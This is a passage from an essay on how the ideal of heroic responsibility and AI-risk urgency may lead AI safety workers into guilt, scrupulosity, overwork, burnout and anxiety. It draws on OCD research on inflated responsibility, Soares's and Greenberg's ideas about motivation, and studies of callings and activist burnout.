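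### Creating, naming or selecting the motive

The ideal may create a sense of responsibility that the reader didn't have before, or it may name one she already had and direct it at AI. It may also select people, if those who already feel responsible for everything are the ones who like the novel and stay, while everyone else stops reading. Which of these happened matters for anyone who blames the ideal for their distress. If chapter 75 made a contented student feel answerable for the survival of humanity, then people should be careful about giving it to teenagers. But if she had felt that way since childhood, she might have brought the same guilt to medicine or the climate, and giving up the ideal might not help her much.

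The evidence that the ideal creates motivation is mostly people's own impressions. Samin says that HPMOR makes readers act, and the first medallist gives it part of the credit. Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, the nurse who expected to leave her job after taking up the ideal, may well be right about what changed her mind. But she had already chosen a job looking after people, so she cared about them to some degree before she read the chapter.

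Soares is the clearest case of someone who already had the motive, but without Yudkowsky's essays he might have gone on designing governments. Even when people say that a book "only" put into words what they had always felt, it can lead them to another career, with higher stakes and a community that shares their standards, and this can change how much the old feeling harms their wellbeing.

There are also signs of selection. The commenter who liked the thought of a million people trying also said they craved stability and were scared of idealism, because plenty of clever people had once believed in communism. Someone like that could read the same essay as Soares and decide to focus on small things. Greenberg's view involves both selection and creation. He told 80,000 Hours that he has been a worrier all his life, but he also expects problems this big, which people feel morally responsible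 for, to cause high rates of worry in people who aren't born worriers.

Respondents to the 2020 survey named the few things, from any part of their lives, that had most increased the good they expected to do. Rose counted 867 answers and found that about 45 to 50% were clearly connected with effective altruism and related ideas. The others included "inherent altruism" and "my mom". Many respondents therefore thought they owed a good deal to their temperament or upbringing, though they were looking back and may have misjudged the causes. They were also nearly all success stories. The sample left out people who read HPMOR and went into unrelated careers, and without them it's impossible to tell whether the novel changed its readers or just appealed to a certain kind of person.

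Soares's case shows that the ideal, as Yudkowsky wrote about it, is not always the source of the motive, but one case can't show how often it is. Naming and selecting are particularly hard to tell apart, because in both cases the person will say that she has always felt this way. They differ in what she would have done if she had never come across the idea, and she can only guess at that.

Olympiads would be a good place to test the novel's effect. If the organisers gave it to every contestant one year, a researcher could compare them some years later with the previous year's contestants, who got nothing. The two groups should be similar in ability and temperament, so if more of those given the novel worked on AI safety, or felt responsible for problems that weren't theirs, the novel would be the likely cause. Samin's 1,500 winners can't be used for this comparison because they had asked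 for the book, and some had already read it.

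## How responsibility without a limit turns into guilt and scrupulosity

A recruit who feels this responsibility, whether she learned it from Harry's speech or already felt it, has a duty that ends only when AI no longer threatens anyone. She can't achieve that alone, and probably nobody will achieve it soon. Harry doesn't accept having tried as an excuse, so by his standard she fails every day until then, and she can feel guilty even when she has done nothing wrong.

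### Why no day's work is enough

Someone who owes her employer forty hours a week has met her obligation once she has worked them. Suppose instead that she feels responsible for making AI safe, and that this would take 10,000 person-years of work. After a year at forty hours a week, 9,999 person-years would remain, and after a year at sixty, 9,998.5 would. The extra thousand hours may be valuable, but they barely reduce the work that remains, so if she feels guilty about that work, they won't make her feel much better.

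More than half the respondents to the survey that Spencer Greenberg's team ran for 80,000 Hours reported guilt. One of them, who saw no end to what the world needs, wrote that "no amount of work registers as enough." Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Greenberg, said rest can feel to her undeserved or self-indulgent. Knowing that people have limits is a helpful first step for her, but it isn't enough to make her feel about rest the way she thinks she should.

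In theory the recruit may rest whenever rest helps her work, but then she has to justify each evening off by showing that she needed it and didn't just want it. Yudkowsky's warning that people are too easily satisfied with their own effort makes this harder to judge. If she takes it to heart, it gives her reason to doubt that she did enough today. She can search the day for a wasted hour, and she will almost always find one. Her guilt then starts to resemble scrupulosity, since she is checking her own conduct for faults and nothing she finds can assure her that she did enough.

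Holly Elmore, in *Coming out of the trance of overresponsibility*, describes a similar trap from her own experience campaigning against superintelligent AI. She finds it easy to feel that saving the world is her job, and therefore that she can do it if she just holds on tighter. Then she gets angry with herself for not making more people see that they shouldn't build superintelligence. This sense of responsibility feels to her like compassion and duty, but she calls it "a delusion of omnipotence." She pictures a finish line that is always slightly out of reach, and each day she doesn't get there seems like her own failure.

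Most people accept that nobody has a duty to do the impossible. Someone who is certain of her duty can wrongly conclude from this that she must be able to fulfill it and isn't trying hard enough. Elmore seems to describe this mistake.

She also explains why guilt is tempting. When she remembers that the threat isn't her fault, she usually cries, because it means that every child, and every opponent she is trying to save, could die even if she does her best. For a moment the helplessness is excruciating and feels like giving up her chance to keep everyone safe. Guilt hurts too, but it lets her believe that the outcome depends on her. She writes that the tragedy is not in her, though she sometimes wishes it were. A few minutes later she feels at peace and gets on with what she can do. This is one campaigner's account of her own mind, and she admits that she often forgets the lesson, so the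 relief evidently doesn't last.

### People with anxiety who disagreed about the rule

A commenter on Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg's 2014 post realised that they were looking at heroic responsibility largely from the perspective of an anxiety disorder. When told they were responsible for something, they couldn't tell whether they were allowed to delegate it, or whether the people officially in charge were unable to do it or just didn't know that they should. A calm person might ask, but an anxious person may well assume the worst on each point and take on the whole job.

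Another commenter replied that an anxiety disorder had shaped their view too, but had led them to the opposite conclusion. Hermione's kind of responsibility, telling the proper authority and trusting it to act, would have driven them mad. They thought it rested on false assumptions about institutions, so anyone who relied on it would face constant disappointment. They had given it up at about Hermione's age. But they had also learned that taking on too much responsibility is a form of irresponsibility, in the same class as complete negligence, and that one can often fix a problem without fixing the system around it.

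The second commenter found the ideal a relief because it gave them permission to act when the authorities didn't, but they had added a limit that Harry's speech doesn't contain. The first commenter heard the same rule as an accusation. Two people with similar temperaments can therefore react to it very differently, and I expect a reader's existing habits of self-blame to matter more than the exact wording.

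A commenter on John Wentworth's post who thinks highly of heroic responsibility still warned that rationalists tend to take responsibility for everything, in an angsty way that is exhausting and counterproductive, and to act as if nobody else could be taking it.

### Blame from a friend

The reader of Wentworth's post whose friend threatened suicide had a harder problem, because somebody else kept telling him that he wasn't doing enough. He got out by telling himself that it was her job to fix her own life and that he had helped her plenty. Harry rejects both as excuses, because the first amounts to saying that somebody else is in charge and the second to saying that he had tried.

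He also noticed that staying wasn't helping her. Someone who cared only about the outcome would have taken this as a reason to do something different, so his guilt was keeping him from focusing on the outcome, which is the point of the ideal. He didn't know whether he would have escaped sooner if he had never heard of heroic responsibility, but he wouldn't have been surprised.

One commenter doubted that responsibility forced on someone still counts as heroic responsibility, and thought the friend's behaviour sounded like emotional blackmail. That may be right, but a better definition wouldn't have helped the man much at the time, because he was applying the rule to himself and needed a reason to refuse.

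Another commenter kept heroic responsibility for the cases where they wanted to help. They thought it a perfectly good principle that people must not harm others but don't have to help them. They would go all out for their best friend if the friend made a stupid mistake and was in great danger. But there were things they would not do to save somebody who was threatening suicide and blaming them, and they were at peace with caring about themselves to that extent. Psychologists have found that the difference between harming and failing to help matters a good deal in obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD).

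### Research on inflated responsibility

Clinicians use "inflated responsibility" to mean an exaggerated belief that one has the decisive power to cause or prevent harm. None of the studies described here tested people who work on AI safety. Most concern patients, many of whom check locks and stoves for hours, so the studies can suggest how guilt might keep itself going in an alignment researcher but can't show that it does.

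In 1985 the psychologist Paul Salkovskis, in *Obsessional-compulsive problems*, proposed that obsessive-compulsive disorder lies less in unwanted thoughts than in how people respond to them. Suppose a woman leaving home suddenly pictures her house on fire. If she dismisses it as a stray thought, she will probably forget it. If she thinks she would be to blame for a fire, she feels she has to go back and check the stove.

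Salkovskis (1999), in *Understanding and treating obsessive compulsive disorder*, later explained why the belief persists. People who interpret a thought this way try to neutralise the danger, pay more attention to signs of it and feel worse, all of which strengthens the belief. The woman who checks her stove may credit the checking when her house doesn't burn down. A researcher who feels guilty on Saturday and opens her laptop may learn something similar, because the guilt eases as soon as she starts work. The next Saturday, she has even less reason to think that she could have taken the day off.

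*Are Responsibility Beliefs*, a paper on responsibility in OCD, reports evidence that people with the disorder regard failing to prevent harm as morally equivalent to causing it. If they believe that preventing the harm is up to them, they will probably carry out their compulsions even when it is very unlikely. Harry comes close to this view when he tells Hermione that whatever happens is her fault. But some moral philosophers also think that letting people die is as bad as killing them, so holding this view does not by itself mean that someone has OCD.

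*Responsibility in obsessive compulsive disorder* (Lopatka, 1994) describes an experiment that tested whether responsibility causes the urge to check by changing who was responsible. It involved 30 people with the disorder and took place mostly in their own homes. Participants might turn the stove on and off, walk into the next room without checking it, and then rate their discomfort and urge to check from 0 to 100. In one condition, the experimenter signed a contract accepting complete responsibility for anything that went wrong, including taking the blame and paying for any damage. In another, the participant signed a contract accepting the same responsibility. Every participant went through both conditions, along with control conditions that left responsibility unchanged.

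In *Perceived responsibility and compulsive checking*, Lopatka and Rachman (1995) reported that participants' discomfort and urge to check fell significantly when the experimenter took over responsibility. Both rose when participants took on more responsibility, but not significantly, possibly because Lopatka had chosen tasks that already made people very uncomfortable (ratings of at least 70), which left little room for an increase. She relied on what participants said they felt and didn't measure how much they checked.

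The experimenter's contract came very close to the handover of responsibility that Harry says is impossible, and these participants felt better once someone else had credibly agreed to take the blame. Eight other people dropped out of the study because they felt no urge to check while the researchers were in their homes, and two of them said the company made them feel safer. An alignment researcher can also have company, but nobody can sign a contract to make up for the damage if humanity goes extinct.

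Lopatka's work also complicates Elmore's explanation. One woman who repeatedly checked her window locks said she would be highly responsible for a burglary but had no control over whether one happened. In the experiment, changing how responsible people felt did not affect how much control they thought they had. Elmore feels better when she remembers that she never controlled everyone's fate, but that reminder may not help someone like the woman with the window locks, who already believes she has no control and feels responsible anyway.

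In *Responsibility and obsessive-compulsive disorder*, Arntz, Voncken and Goosen (2007) gave a classification task to patients with OCD, patients with other anxiety problems and people with no disorder, and made some in each group feel highly responsible for the result. The OCD patients with high responsibility checked more, and reported more OCD-like experiences, than any other group. This supports the claim that responsibility can cause checking, but it also suggests that the same pressure affects people very differently. Reading chapter 75 may harm a student already prone to obsessive doubt but not a contented one. A laboratory task is a weak test of this because it can't reproduce the effect of believing for ten years that the world is at stake.

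### Why checking doesn't bring certainty

The mental health website National Elf Service describes a model, published by the psychologist Jack Rachman in 2002, in which people check compulsively only when they both feel personally responsible for preventing harm and are unsure whether their efforts have removed it. Haring set out to test the model in *To check or not to check*, which lists three things that should multiply the checking: how responsible the person feels, how probable she thinks the harm is, and how severe it would be.

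A researcher who takes Harry's rule literally and expects extinction would score high on all three, and she gets little feedback that could settle her doubts. If Rachman's model applies outside the clinic, she is in about the worst position it describes. Her checking might consist of rereading an email to a policymaker six times, or repeatedly asking colleagues whether her project is really the most useful one. Some of that is careful work, but it becomes a problem when an answer satisfies her for only an hour before she has to ask again.

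More checking may not help, because feeling responsible can make people less sure. *Enhanced perceived responsibility decreases metamemory but not memory accuracy in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (Moritz, Wahl and colleagues, 2007) reports on a computerised memory test given to 28 patients with the disorder and 28 healthy people under two scenarios. When the patients felt more responsible, they trusted their memories less, though their memories were no worse. By analogy, a researcher who feels responsible for everyone's survival may become less confident in her day's work even when it is as good as ever.

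The analogy is limited because the researcher has arguments for her fear and her work may do some good. Someone who checks a locked door for the tenth time is guarding against a very unlikely burglary, and the extra check adds almost no protection. *Beliefs, compulsive behavior and reduced confidence in control*, a modelling paper, attributes compulsions partly to people underestimating how well their actions prevent harm, but the researcher may be right that she has little influence over AI. A therapist therefore can't treat her guilt simply by showing her that the danger is imaginary or that she has already dealt with it.

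Reviewers have also questioned whether inflated responsibility is specific to OCD. *The Specificity of Inflated Responsibility Beliefs to OCD* (Pozza and Dettore, 2014) combined 22 studies with 8,541 participants. Patients with OCD scored 1.13 standard deviations higher than healthy people on responsibility measures. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average patient scored higher than about 87% of healthy people. The gap between OCD patients and patients with anxiety disorders was smaller, at 0.66 standard deviations, and publication bias may have inflated it, since journals are more likely to print positive results. Pozza and Dettore suggest that inflated responsibility could be a factor in many disorders, which would make it more relevant to anxious people in AI safety who have never had a compulsion. However, the studies compared people at a single time, so they can't show whether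 the beliefs came before the illness.

Researchers also disagree about whether beliefs about responsibility do much harm by themselves. *Metacognition, Responsibility, and Perfectionism in Obsessive–Compulsive Disorder* (Grøtte, Solem and colleagues, 2015) describes a rival model in which obsessive-compulsive symptoms come mainly from beliefs about thoughts and rituals, such as the belief that thinking of a disaster makes it more likely, and inflated responsibility is a by-product. But *Responsibility, metacognition and unrealistic pessimism in obsessive-compulsive disorder* (2013), a study of 34 patients and 34 healthy people, found that responsibility still predicted symptoms after controlling for such beliefs. The sample is small, and the question seems open. If the rival model is right, a scrupulous researcher could give up heroic responsibility and still check herself just as much.

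### Soares's attempt to replace guilt

Nate Soares experienced guilt himself during his years of trying to save the world. In *Replacing guilt* (So8res, 2015), he describes two kinds of people who are motivated by it. Some feel terrible after binge-watching television, which gives them a burning need to do something the next day. Others feel guilty whenever they stop working before they literally fall over. He considers guilt an unhealthy and inefficient motive, and thinks it is especially common among effective altruists. In the series that followed, also called *Replacing Guilt*, he aims to replace guilt entirely with intrinsic motivation.

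He first encourages readers to find something larger than themselves that they care about. Then, in the part of *Replacing Guilt* called "Drop your obligations", he asks them to imagine that there is nothing they "should" be doing and notice where they would put their efforts. If our researcher would still work on alignment, she can do it because she wants people to live, without needing the threat of guilt to make her start. If she wouldn't, she has at least learned that guilt was her main motive.

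Soares also has methods for dealing with guilt when it comes up, which Andy Matuschak's notes on the series list as refinement, internalization and realism. Refinement means finding a specific action that one could have taken instead. A researcher who can't act on the thought "I didn't do enough today" might refine it to "I should have asked a colleague about the failed experiment before running it a third time", and then ask the colleague tomorrow. If she can't think of any better action that was open to her, it is hard to see what she has to feel guilty about.

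According to Matuschak's notes, most people think of rest as the state they return to when their obligations are finished. Someone with an unlimited obligation never gets there. Soares suggests thinking of rest instead as a state in which a person is moving at a pace she can keep up, so she doesn't have to earn it by finishing first.

Soares later wrote that within a few months three people had told him he had broken their motivation systems. One cared less about their work, another couldn't force themselves to do it any more, and the third could no longer use guilt to motivate themselves. He thought this was partly the intended effect, but he hadn't meant to leave them without any motivation, and he went on to write more about sources of motivation other than guilt.

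### Greenberg's "clean" and "dirty" fuel

Greenberg is more cautious about taking guilt away. He told 80,000 Hours about a distinction between "dirty fuel" and "clean fuel" that he had heard from Stephen Zerfas, a guest on his podcast. People use dirty fuel when they get things done by being harsh on themselves. Greenberg concedes that this often works, but says it does tremendous psychological harm and may not be sustainable. Clean fuel is any motive without that harm, such as curiosity, a reward or the pleasure of working with somebody else.

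Greenberg thinks people learn to use dirty fuel when they are young. A child tells herself that she isn't doing enough, gets better marks, and concludes that being harsh with herself caused the improvement. As an adult she is afraid to stop, because she has never found out what she would do without it. Greenberg therefore suggests trying other motives on small, low-stakes tasks to see whether they work as well, rather than switching all at once.

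Rodriguez asked how this would work if she wanted to learn about a subject mainly because people might judge her for not knowing it. Greenberg told her to look for other reasons. If she found the subject interesting, she could plan a project around the part that excites her instead of getting through the material as fast as possible. She might also find that fear of judgment was her only reason, which he thinks is worth knowing too.

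It can be hard to tell whether someone has found a better motive or just stopped caring. Clearer Thinking's *How To Pursue Goals without Striving* (2026), Greenberg's podcast episode with Zerfas, discusses a similar problem in meditation, where people who seem to be cultivating equanimity may only be numbing themselves. One rough test is whether the researcher still notices when a project is failing and does something about it.

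### Whether the remedies keep the ideal

Soares keeps Harry's concern with outcomes, writing in *Replacing Guilt* that in the end only what actually happens will count. But he also thinks that all anyone needs to do at a given moment is take the available action that seems most likely to lead to a good future. A person who has done that has nothing left to answer for, even if the future turns out badly. Soares has therefore abandoned heroic responsibility if it means being answerable for the outcome, but he has kept nearly all of it if it means only what a person is willing to do about the outcome, as some early readers of the novel thought.

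A researcher could in principle follow Greenberg's advice to motivate herself with curiosity and good company while still holding herself answerable for preventing extinction. But he also recommends feeling good about the good one is doing, which is hard to do by Harry's standard. She would have to count a partial solution as a success, when by that standard it is only an unfinished job.

Elmore rejects responsibility for the outcome most openly, and she carries on with the work. She says that all anyone can do is the next right action, and that her deepest motive is to protect people who don't know they are in danger. Her campaigning might look just like that of someone who holds the ideal.

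Wanting to help won't satisfy a researcher who believes she has a duty to. If she shares Rodriguez's sense that guilt is the correct response to not doing more, she will hear "drop your obligations" as advice to ignore a fact. She could instead give up only the claim that having done her best is no excuse, and go on believing that the outcome matters, that telling the authorities isn't enough and that the work isn't finished. Then she could fail to save the world on a given day without having done anything wrong. She would still have to be honest about whether she had done her best, and a scrupulous person will find that hard.

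## How urgency turns into overwork and burnout

A researcher who can never be sure she did her best can at least work until she is exhausted, because then nobody could accuse her of holding back. If she expects powerful AI within a few years, working this way may even seem sensible. But people who do so often become unable to work at all, and then they feel guilty about that too.

### The sprint and the collapse

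Luisa Rodriguez consulted therapists before interviewing Spencer Greenberg for 80,000 Hours. They told her that after the early excitement, some people enter a chronic, low-grade state of emergency and feel they can't slow down. In those who have done the work for longer, the stress turns into burnout, often in a cycle of giving their work everything, neglecting their own needs and eventually crashing. One respondent to the survey by Greenberg's team had swung between being "frantic and anxious" while working as hard as possible and being "deeply burnt out and procrastinating."

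Suppose our researcher reads that a new AI model has passed a test she had expected no model to pass for years. She starts working evenings and weekends, and for a while it goes well. To make time, she stops exercising and seeing her friends, and she sleeps less. By the second month she is reading the same page three times without taking it in, and one Monday she can't make herself start. She spends the next few weeks at her desk, neither working nor resting, and counts the days she is losing. When some of her energy returns, she feels she has to make up for those days, so she begins another sprint before she has recovered.

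Heroic responsibility makes each personal sacrifice easy to justify. Missing one dinner with a friend is a tiny loss compared with extinction. The same is true of the next dinner, so someone who reasons this way never thinks she ought to keep one.

Greenberg thinks people burn out partly because they neglect some of their intrinsic values, the things they care about for their own sake, such as their friends, their own pleasure and the welfare of strangers. He believes everyone has several of these, and that when someone neglects one for the sake of a mission, it becomes harder and harder to ignore. If he is right, a week in bed won't be enough for our researcher, because she will still be lonely afterwards. Rodriguez recognised the conflict. Part of her had wanted to work 80-hour weeks because that seemed the most moral thing to do, and she had to grieve for that ambition when she decided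 to become a mother.

This is Greenberg's impression of human psychology. It would be hard to disprove, since almost anyone who has burned out can look back and find something they neglected. But it does explain why people who love their work can still burn out if they do nothing else.

### An emergency without an end date

Someone who expects powerful AI in two years rather than thirty may decide to spend her savings, neglect her friends and go short of sleep, because she doubts she will need money, friends or good health later. Rodriguez said that some people who work on these problems are deciding whether to delay or forgo having children, because the next few years could be the most important of their careers.

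Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills, wrote about burnout in a LessWrong post on emergencies and AI risk. She used the word to mean working hard at the expense of one's long-term resources and capacities. She saw more of it than she would expect to be best for helping with AI risk, and she wasn't sure why.

Urgency may lead to overwork partly because AI risk has the stakes of an emergency but no known end date. A student who stays up all night before an exam knows she can sleep the next day. An AI safety researcher doesn't know when she will be able to rest. Her colleagues disagree about whether superintelligent AI is two years away or twenty, and every impressive new model can feel like the start of the final stretch.

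The wish to be admired for hard work, which Rodriguez had noticed in herself, can also keep people overworking. Greenberg worries that they can end up competing over who can "grind themselves the hardest", and may carry on past the point where anyone admires it. He doesn't think anybody wants the community to be like this.

Rodriguez traced her cycles of sprinting, and her guilt about not managing a few extra hours a week, partly to a feeling that she was special and might be one of the few people who could make a difference. She now thinks it more accurate to say that she is playing a part, though not an enormous one, and that a few more hours this week won't save the world. She was unsure what to do with this thought, because 80,000 Hours wants people to be ambitious. Greenberg agreed that feeling less special might relieve her guilt, since people tend to feel responsible only for what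 they can affect. But he preferred to ask whether she had done anything wrong, because he doubted that morality requires everyone who could make a difference to work 80 hours a week.

Harry's rule encourages the feeling Rodriguez distrusts. If our researcher is responsible for the whole outcome, it is natural for her to think the outcome depends on how she spends Saturday.

### Suffering as proof of caring

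Our researcher may also work herself to exhaustion because she takes exhaustion as a sign that she cares. The LessWrong user alkjash criticised this belief in the 2020 post "Pain is not the unit of Effort". As a child, alkjash studied mathematics most evenings with their mother supervising. She brought a snack and suggested a break when alkjash looked tired or uncomfortable, but added more hours when alkjash smiled for too long, because she took this as a sign of effort to spare. As an adult, alkjash still had the nagging thought that a happy person isn't trying hard enough.

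The post also describes a friend who kept asking for advice. alkjash told him that he wasn't really trying, meaning that he hadn't used every tool he had, such as spending money to make a problem go away. The friend was already putting in time and willpower to the point of burnout, and he took the remark to mean that he should hurt himself more. alkjash compares this to a crowd of people throwing themselves at closed front doors when nobody has tried the doorknob.

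A safety researcher can't show her colleagues a safer world, but they can see that she answers emails at midnight. They start to treat her exhaustion as evidence that she takes the problem seriously, and she may come to do the same. Taken strictly, heroic responsibility should protect people from this mistake, because it gives no credit for effort, however exhausting.

One commenter on the post described doing this at work. They feared that if they were happy and relaxed and then performed badly, they would seem not to have cared about their collaborators. They felt that suffering visibly gave them some protection from criticism. They thought most of this was in their own head, but added that a boss who measures effort by pain will evaluate people that way.

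The post offers two slogans as a cure: if it hurts, you are probably doing it wrong, and if you aren't happy, you aren't trying your best. A commenter objected that elite athletes put themselves through a ridiculous amount of pain, and suspected that people doing intellectual work could also gain by accepting more of it, for example by spending weekends in the lab. In reply, alkjash conceded that the slogans rested on weaker grounds than the main claim, which was only that people who measure effort by pain will overlook methods that are pleasant and work better. Salamon suggested turning the slogans into questions to ask yourself, because a person may work very hard, very effectively and very unhappily.

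The narrower claim seems right, and it doesn't require believing that good work is always pleasant. Greenberg argues for rest using the example of an athlete who cares only about winning at the Olympics. She doesn't stress her body to the limit every day, he says, because she would perform worse. The commenter and Greenberg are both right about athletes, who train painfully and then rest on purpose, but a researcher in a sprint copies the painful training without the planned rest.

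### What the extra hours produce

In *The 12 Levers*, their book on self-improvement, Greenberg and the psychologist Jeremy Stevenson give an equation for how much value a person produces. As Greenberg explained it to 80,000 Hours, it has three factors:

$$\text{value produced}=\text{time}\times\text{efficiency}\times\text{importance}$$

Time is the number of hours a person works. Efficiency is how much she gets done per hour, and importance is how much the task matters by her own values. If the task doesn't matter to her at all, she produces nothing of value however long or fast she works.

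More hours help only if the other factors don't fall too far. If our researcher goes from 45 hours a week to 60, she increases her time by a third. If tiredness then cuts her efficiency by a quarter, she produces the same amount as before. She may also stop asking whether she has picked the right project, and a poor choice can reduce her output by more than the extra hours add. Greenberg thinks people add hours because it is the simplest and most obvious thing to do. It can work for someone who is underworking, but he considers it the worst way for many productive people to get more done. He says he is prone to it himself.

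A cycle of sprints and collapses can lose even if hours are all that count. As an illustration, with invented figures, suppose our researcher works 70 hours a week for eight weeks, collapses, and manages 10 hours a week for the next six. Over the 14 weeks she averages

$$\frac{8\times 70+6\times 10}{14}=\frac{620}{14}\approx 44 \text{ hours a week}$$

A colleague who works a steady 45 hours a week does 630 hours in the same 14 weeks, which is 10 more, and she also sees her friends.

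The result depends heavily on how long the collapse lasts. If our researcher recovers after four weeks, she averages 50 hours a week and comes out ahead. She breaks even if the collapse lasts 40 days. The calculation also probably overstates her output, because it treats the seventieth hour of a week as being as productive as the thirtieth.

Whether a sprint makes sense also depends on when the work is needed. After eight weeks, she has worked 560 hours and her colleague has worked 360. If a parliament were voting on an AI law at the end of the eighth week, she would have been right to sprint, provided she then took a proper rest. But if she is sprinting because she expects superintelligent AI in two years, she has time for about seven of these cycles, and on these figures her colleague works more hours than she does over each one. So even expecting superintelligent AI that soon doesn't justify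 working as though the deadline were next month.

This argument should appeal to someone who cares only about the outcome, but Rodriguez has noticed that some people in her community are suspicious of the word "sustainability". She thinks they worry that people use it to excuse self-indulgence. She answers that a free weekend can be both pleasant and useful, and that the pleasure is no evidence that it isn't useful.

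### Pressure without power

A commenter on Salamon's post about emergencies attributed burnout more to poor working conditions than to researchers driving themselves too hard. In the cases they thought of, people usually faced a lot of pressure and high expectations but had little power, management or resources. Others had acted on a promise of support and community and later found that it wasn't there.

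Someone could burn out at an AI safety organisation without ever having felt responsible for the survival of humanity. An events manager who believes only in ordinary responsibility may have six weeks to arrange a conference, no authority to approve spending, and a director who doesn't answer her messages. Many jobs in the field are also insecure, which would wear her down whatever she thought about AI.

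Salamon liked the observation and connected it with urgency. She had sometimes heard people argue that because AI risk is an emergency, managers shouldn't spend time improving poor working conditions for others. Her post hadn't tried to work out whether this makes sense even on its own terms, partly because it involves trade-offs between people. She also suspected that some people half-deliberately avoid finding out whether the promised support is real, because hoping for it helps them get more work out of themselves. Others who want a particular piece of work done may let them go on hoping. She admitted that this was harder to verify, and wished that people would spend more time building a community and less time leading newcomers to expect one. Someone replied more gloomily, comparing the newcomers to members of cargo cults, who built imitation airfields in the hope that planes would bring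 them goods. The reply suggested that the newcomers keep going because reality without the dream seems empty.

If Salamon is right about the managers, one person's sense of emergency can burn out another. A director who feels responsible for preventing extinction may think it wrong to spend an afternoon deciding who approves the conference budget. That neglect can burn out the events manager, even though she doesn't share the director's ideal.

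Good management can't fully protect someone who holds the ideal of heroic responsibility. Our researcher may have a considerate boss and all the computing power she asks for, but if the ideal makes her feel answerable for what AI companies and governments do, she still has a great deal of responsibility and almost no power, as in the bad job the commenter described.

### Zookeepers and other people with a calling

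Organisational psychologists have studied people who see their work as a calling, a feeling something like our researcher's. For *The call of the wild*, Bunderson and Thompson (2009) interviewed zookeepers in the United States, then tested the resulting hypotheses in a survey of keepers from 157 zoos in the US and Canada. The keepers' idea of a calling resembled that of the Protestant reformers, who saw it as the place in the working world that a person was meant to fill. Those with a calling found more meaning in their work and identified more strongly with their occupation. They were also more likely to see the work as a moral duty, to sacrifice pay, free time and comfort for it, and to hold their zoo to a higher standard. A summary from BYU, Thompson's university, adds that they were more satisfied with their work.

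In these findings, keepers who saw their work as a calling gave up more for it, which supports one step in the path from duty to burnout. The findings don't show that those keepers burned out, and satisfied people can make sacrifices for a long time.

In the broader evidence, people with stronger callings tend to have less strain, which counts against the idea that a sense of duty alone causes burnout. *Calling and the Good Life* (Dobrow, Weisman and colleagues, 2023) combined 201 papers on callings, covering about 186,000 people. Strain, a category that included burnout, exhaustion, anxiety and poor sleep, was measured in 25 samples. Its correlation with calling was −0.23, where 0 would mean no relationship and −1 would mean that strain fell in perfect step with calling. The correlation was almost the same, at −0.24, for scales that treat a calling as a duty to society or a destiny.

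The figure may not apply directly to our researcher. Most research on callings measures people at a single time, so it can't show whether a calling protects them from exhaustion or whether exhausted people stop feeling called. Some people who burned out may have left the occupation before anyone surveyed them. The survey questions also concern a different belief from heroic responsibility. A nurse can agree that the most important thing about her career is that it helps others, and still think that her duty ends with her shift.

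The correlation also varies considerably between settings. Dobrow and colleagues estimated that it would lie between −0.54 and 0.13 in most comparable settings, so people with stronger callings may be under more strain in some of them. They mention a study of church ministers in which those with strong callings worked longer hours, slept worse and had less energy in the morning. They also suggest, with the zookeepers in mind, that a moral ideal can be too high for anyone to attain. To avoid the pain of failing, people may then work longer for less money or become fiercely critical of their employer. Heroic responsibility sets about as high an ideal as possible, so it may be one of the exceptions, although the average correlation can't show whether it is.

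### Burnout among activists

Activists are more like AI safety workers than zookeepers are, because they are trying to change something large that they don't control. George Mason University's *Mason professors delve into causes, symptoms of burnout among activists* (2016) describes activist burnout as what happens when once highly committed people grow exhausted and can no longer take part effectively. Paul Gorski, one of those professors and a longtime activist, had studied it with Cher Chen by interviewing 22 social justice and human rights activists in the United States about their own burnout.

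Some of what Gorski found sounds very like heroic responsibility. According to Refinery29 (2022), one of the four main causes of burnout he identified is that activists are so aware of the oppression they are fighting that they often feel responsible for ending it. He said in Vice's *When Dismantling Power Dismantles You Instead* that burnout can result when activists feel an urgent need to dismantle huge systems but change comes slowly. About half of the activists in one of his papers had left activism. In another study, Gorski and Chen looked at activists in social justice education, who felt guilty about looking after themselves or even talking about burnout because their movement had a culture of martyrdom, according to the sociology website The Society Pages. Activists who feel this guilt can't easily ask for help before they collapse.

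But activists also blame their burnout on how colleagues treat them, which feeling less responsible for the cause would not prevent. Participants of colour in the education study faced racism inside the movement, which hastened their burnout. *Racism, Whiteness, and Burnout in Antiracism Movements* draws on interviews with 22 activists of colour, all of whom had burned out, and lists five ways white activists had contributed, including undermining the work of activists of colour, being unwilling to act, and taking credit for their ideas. Faunalytics' *No One’s Paying Me To Cry*, which discusses a 2018 interview study of 17 animal activists, lists infighting between organisations and discrimination within the movement as sources of stress, along with political opposition and a lack of public support.

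The interviews are good evidence that activists experience both kinds of pressure, but much weaker evidence about which matters more, because the samples are small and the interviewees were explaining their own burnout in hindsight. The interviews also lack a comparison group of equally committed activists who kept going, so it's impossible to say whether a sense of responsibility is more common among those who burned out.

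### How to tell the causes apart

A better study would begin before anyone was exhausted. Researchers could ask people starting AI safety jobs how responsible they feel for whether a catastrophe happens. Over the next few years, they could record each person's hours, authority, contract and manager, and see who burns out.

If the ideal causes the burnout, people who hold it strongly should burn out more often than colleagues who do similar work for the same manager. They should also work hours that nobody asked for, and keep doing so after moving to a better-run organisation. If working conditions cause it, burnout should be concentrated in badly run teams. It should be about as common among events managers who have never heard of Harry's speech as among researchers who live by it, and those researchers should recover once they have a competent manager, even if they still feel responsible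 for preventing extinction.

If the ideal burns people out by making them work longer, comparing only people who work the same hours will hide much of the harm it does. Adjusting for pay or job security could cause the same problem, because people who feel a moral duty may accept terms that others would refuse, as the zookeepers did.

The ideal and the job may also combine to cause burnout. Our researcher might stay for three years under a manager most people would have left after six months, because she thinks leaving would mean abandoning the problem. She would have been fine if she had had a better manager or felt free to quit. To find out how common this is, an organisation could give a random half of its teams more authority and a manager with time for them, then compare burnout between the two halves a year later. If burnout fell among most of the staff but not among those who feel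 answerable for the outcome, better management would not be enough for them.

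## How expecting catastrophe turns into lasting anxiety

Reasonable hours and a good manager may keep our researcher from burning out, but she can still lie awake expecting everyone she knows to die. Anyone who believes the forecasts can feel this fear, including people who have never thought of working on AI. But heroic responsibility can prolong it by making her feel that she has no right to stop thinking about the danger.

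### Fear without duty

In August 2023 Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist who treats people working on AI safety, posted *6 non-obvious mental health issues specific to AI safety* on LessWrong. One reply came from a parent who didn't work in the field and felt unable to contribute to it. The parent had learned how serious the threat was only after having a second child, and now expected both children to be young adults at best when disaster struck, and saw no way to keep them safe. The parent knew it was irrational to feel responsible for the children's future suffering, but couldn't stop.

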